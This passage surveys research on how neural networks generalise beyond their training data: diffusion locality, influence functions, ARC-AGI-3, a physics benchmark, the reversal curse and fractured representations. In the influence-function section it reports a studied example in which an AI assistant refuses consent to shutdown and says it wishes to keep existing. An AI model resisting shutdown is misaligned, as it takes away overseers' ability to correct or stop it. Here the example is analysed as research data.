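Locality can thus explain novelty without high-level abstraction, so a new picture is not in itself evidence that the generator has features for objects. However, these networks were small and lacked attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For a network with attention, trained on the everyday objects, the local formula's median match fell to 77%, compared with 48% for the unrestricted formula, which only copies. In many cases, this network seemed to turn the local formula's jumble of patches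 into a recognizable object.

Favero and colleagues found that the outputs of diffusion models become consistent over longer distances with more training data. Small patches may explain much of the variety in generated pictures, but patches alone could not ensure this consistency.

### More objects than in any training picture

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends the theory of patches to instructions that ask for particular contents, such as captions. Bradley tested whether a model trained on computer-drawn scenes of one to three objects could draw more than three when told where to put them.

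The number of objects the model could draw depended on how it received their positions. It could draw up to seven when a grid marked the positions of all the objects, but no more than three when it received the positions as a list. When the grid marked only one object per training picture, the model could handle at most two marked positions.

The theory explains what a successful model needs to learn. Suppose that each instruction $c_j$ affects only its own region $M_j$ of the picture, and that the regions are independent of each other and of the background. The probability of a picture is then a product:

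$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_k)=p(x_{\text{background}})\prod_{j=1}^{k}p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

Denoising depends on how the logarithm of this probability changes with each pixel. Each pixel in region $M_j$ appears in only one factor, so denoising it depends only on the instruction $c_j$ and the pixels in $M_j$. A network that has learned to denoise this way does not need to learn anything new when the number of objects rises from three to seven.

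Measurements were consistent with the locality explanation. In the model that reached seven objects, each part of the picture responded mainly to nearby instructions while the noise was heavy, which was not the case in the two models that failed. Bradley then rebuilt the model that had received only one marked position per picture, using an architecture that enforced locality. Trained on the same data, the rebuilt model could draw nine objects. This is good evidence that locality can cause such generalization, at least in scenes whose objects hardly interact.

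Ordinary captions are harder, because a word such as *watercolor* affects the whole picture. Bradley found that in SDXL, a large image generator, each word of a caption had nearly the same influence at different positions in the picture. SDXL also rarely succeeded when a caption gave three different animals their own places. Any locality would have to exist among the network's features, with style features depending on style words and animal features on animal words.

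The evidence that concepts act on separate features is suggestive at best. If they did, the changes they cause in the activations should be perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of zero. For animals, art styles, foods and accessories in SDXL, the similarity was 0.27–0.33 between categories and 0.41–0.47 within them. Concepts from different categories are more separate than concepts from the same category, but far from fully separate. The difference between the two was only slightly larger in the activations than in the output pixels.

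SDXL's training data is secret, so nobody outside the company that made it can be sure which combinations are new. Bradley therefore repeated the analysis on a generator with known training data and found similar results. That generator could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination absent from its training set. If locality among features explains such pictures, it no longer competes with high-level features as an explanation, because the network must have features for cows and candlesticks before it can keep them apart.

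## How far beyond the training data models reach

The training data of the leading language models, like SDXL's, are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check whether a prompt is new to a model. Even if they had all the text, they would have to decide what counts as new.

### Several kinds of novelty

A prompt can be new in its wording, its topic, its combination of familiar parts or the method needed to answer it. A school problem about sharing walnuts among llamas may have wording that nobody has used before, but it needs the same division as many other problems. A famous riddle with one word changed is almost entirely familiar, yet it may need different reasoning. A model's success with new wording is therefore weak evidence that it can handle problems that need new methods.

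Searching the training data for test questions finds only copied wording. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which reworded test questions escaped such searches and still affected a model's score. Keeping the questions secret is safer, but a developer can still use a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones.

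In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes that models have been trained, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its first two sets of grid puzzles. The puzzle files store each color as an integer. The foundation's prompt to Gemini 3 didn't name the puzzles or explain which integer stood for which color, but the model's written reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Its training data therefore very probably included puzzles of this kind.

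### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to find out which training documents contributed to an answer. A model that copies should depend heavily on a few documents that contain the answer, while a model that applies a general method should depend a little on each of many documents that demonstrate the method. The direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the results, but this would take far too much compute for large models.

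Influence functions, an older statistical technique, estimate the result without retraining. Suppose that training gave one document $x$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The influence of $x$ is the rate at which the log-probability of the model's answer would change:

$$\mathcal I(x)=\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log p(\text{answer})\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\text{answer})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(x)$$

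Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal L(x)$ is the loss on the document $x$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. A document has a large positive influence if training on it would shift the weights in a way that also makes the answer more likely. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, first applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared phrases with this answer. One was a news report about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the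 largest model, the top passages shared few words with the answer but had a related theme. In one, a spaceship's computer talks with a crew that is about to leave it behind, and in another a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

As models grew, training passages influenced their outputs in more abstract ways. The most abstract influences were concentrated in the middle layers, where later work also found most of the features that languages share. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data and considered only the MLP weights, so they probably missed some influential passages.

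Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. For two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. For the other half, the models had to do two-step arithmetic, find the slope of a line or solve a linear equation, and they wrote out their steps.

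For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, it almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others too, even though the problems used different numbers. For most slope problems, several of the 100 most influential documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation. Each factual question, by contrast, depended on its own documents.

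Researchers disagree about how far to trust these rankings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to crude approximations and, more fundamentally, to the fact that a change in a model's weights need not match a change in its behavior. Ruis and colleagues checked their version by removing the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. The broad contrast between facts and procedures is therefore more credible than the rank of any single document. That contrast also concerns a modest kind of novelty, in which a model applies a familiar procedure to new numbers.

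### Games without instructions

The foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* to require more than that. It consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also compared the games with each other, and considered two too similar if a single program could play both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. This comparison tests how different the games are from each other, but not how different they are from a model's training data.

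The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying actions at random earns little. People could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. At the time, this looked like good evidence that such models could not handle unfamiliar rules. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

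### Physics without published answers

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of novelty with 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published. In one problem, the solver had to find a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. One of the paper's own authors took about a day to solve it. The answers were new, but Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them.

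| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Losing access to the literature made little difference, although many problems depend on formulas from specific papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of that literature. But models also need to adapt formulas to new problems. With web search, Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional problem unchanged, while the stronger models adapted them correctly. In several other cases, Astra's answer differed from the expert's and turned out to be right.

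Each model attempted the set only once, so small differences in the table mean little. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked that way.

### What else raises the scores

Layered features don't account for all of these results. The scores measure whole systems, and a large part of them comes from the written reasoning that models produce before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the effect of this reasoning with 136 groups of simple questions. Each group contains four close variants, and a model passes only if it answers all four correctly on four tries each. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of the groups when it answered immediately and 44.7% when it could reason at length, with the same weights and therefore the same features available. On math and symbol-manipulation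 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the groups with high reasoning effort and 55.1% with low effort.

Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that a program can check. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current models can automate work when they know the field well and training could provide exact feedback. It also reports that, in March 2026, models without written reasoning still did poorly on its original 2019 puzzles. Tools and setup also affect results. The physics agents wrote and ran their own programs, and Astra gained 30 points on *ARC-AGI-3* from an adapted setup.

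Features probably remain essential, since the model processes its own written reasoning through the same layers. But these comparisons don't measure how much features contribute. To measure that, researchers would need to intervene on features while a model works on an unfamiliar task, as the swap experiments did with simpler questions.

### Facts stored in one direction

A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with invented celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers trained models on sentences such as *Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"*. When a prompt gave the description and left out the name, the right name was no more likely than random words.

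The training loss may explain this, because the sentence trains the model to predict the film after the name but never the name after the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training only on forward facts leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. Grosse and colleagues had found a matching pattern using influence functions. A training passage lost nearly all its influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

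Some sentences can't be validly reversed. *Ann is a doctor* doesn't imply that the next doctor someone mentions is Ann, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a careless test could reward false inferences. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each description to only one person. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders largely removed the reversal failure, so misunderstanding of inverse relations doesn't seem to be the cause either.

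For facts about the real world, the gap is now smaller but remains. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when the question followed the usual direction and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. The study concludes that models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. A simpler possible explanation is that multiple-choice questions supply the candidate names, so a model can start from each name and check it in the direction it learned.

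Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training methods that improve answers to reverse questions by having the model fill in gaps anywhere in a sentence. These methods worked only when the name itself was sometimes the gap. Probes and distances between activations suggested that the models stored the two directions of a fact as separate entries, so better answers to reverse questions need not come from a more abstract representation of the fact.

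The limit applies to facts stored in the weights. When a fact such as *Tim loves tea* is in the prompt instead, a model can usually look it up in either direction.

### Combining two stored facts

Mikita Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans reported a related limit in 2024. They trained models on invented facts that form chains, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models could combine two facts when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't, they could still combine facts that had appeared together, but they did no better than chance on facts from separate training documents.

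Models did find and use an unspoken intermediate concept in the prompts about Dallas and web-spinning animals, but those prompts involve well-known facts, which the training data repeat in many forms and sometimes side by side. A later version of the study by Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine one invented fact with one real one, which also suggests that how a model learned a fact affects how it can use that fact.

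One possible explanation is the order in which a model's layers run. Geva and colleagues found that early layers supply many of the attributes of a name in the prompt. If a model works out the spouse's name only in a middle layer, it may already have passed the layers that hold the spouse's birthplace. Once the model writes the name down, the name becomes input, and the next pass can process it from the first layer. Facts that appear thousands of times in the training data may be available in more layers, though the experiments described here don't test this.

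### Inconsistent answers to simple questions

Kelly and colleagues designed their questions to be easy for people. Some involve counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, while others involve sorting a list or following the path of an arrow. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but when all 16 answers in a group had to be right, they passed only 85.8% of the groups on average.

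| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. If Astra's errors fell at random, it would succeed only about 70% of the time. It did better because its errors cluster on a few questions.

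Models usually have the ability a question tests, and their errors come from some detail of that particular question. A model that lacked an ability such as counting objects should fail all four variants of a counting question. Yet among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the four-variant groups with any error had errors on just one variant. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant, with few errors on the other three.

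About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, mostly the positions, directions and numbers of objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text, probably because it can't recover details that the model failed to extract from the image. In another 8%, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one in the question, or accepted a false premise. Features that ignore small differences in wording help a model with new prompts, but they could cause errors when the answer depends on such a difference. Kelly and colleagues studied only answers, so this explanation is untested. An AI judge classified the errors by cause, and a second judge agreed in 84% of cases.

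These figures exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether a person could get 16 right in a row.

### Correct outputs from disordered networks

GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it answered 10 on all three tries when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) see such failures as a sign that networks can learn one concept as several disconnected pieces. They call these representations "fractured", and "entangled" if concepts that should be independent also interfere with each other. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned a single procedure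 for adding or may simply have covered more cases with separate ones, which correct answers alone can't distinguish.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can draw a similar picture of each neuron's output. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred networks over many generations by choosing pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights in an equivalent architecture.

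The two skulls look identical, but the networks that produce them differ inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves match only at the output. Changing any one weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Combinations of neurons were also disordered.

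An obvious objection is that a network trained on one picture has no reason to learn symmetry, because it never has to draw anything else. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, though they think it might also produce more fragments. Some evidence from language models suggests that their representations are not generally disordered. A single swap from *France* to *China* changed the answers to several kinds of question, which should not happen if each question had its own copy of the concept. Facts stored separately in each direction fit the hypothesis better, as does a transformer, cited by Kumar and colleagues, that learned to track the board in Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, but it computed that state with many narrow rules for particular squares.

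Gradient descent can also produce less disordered features than it did with the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and produced partly symmetric, reusable features. They measured success by the share of weights they could nudge without making the object unrecognizable. That share peaked at a particular depth for each picture, and it was zero for three standard ways of shrinking a network. Avoiding the disorder therefore took the right depth and connections.

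Two of Kumar's coauthors have since tested whether orderly representations help a network generalize. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first when its activations were easy to compress. They tried this on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a task in which models often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the added reward, the transformer solved new examples after about one-twelfth as many training steps as without it. This is the most direct evidence that orderly representations matter for generalization, but Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large language models.

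Kumar and colleagues expect disorder in a model's representations to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where training data are scarce. Recent results count against a strong version of this prediction. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In theoretical physics, agents had not made a notable breakthrough on their own by October 2026. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents that propose new research problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and they rarely switch to a more tractable question when the first is too hard. Fractured representations could cause this, but so could training that mainly rewards answers a program can check.
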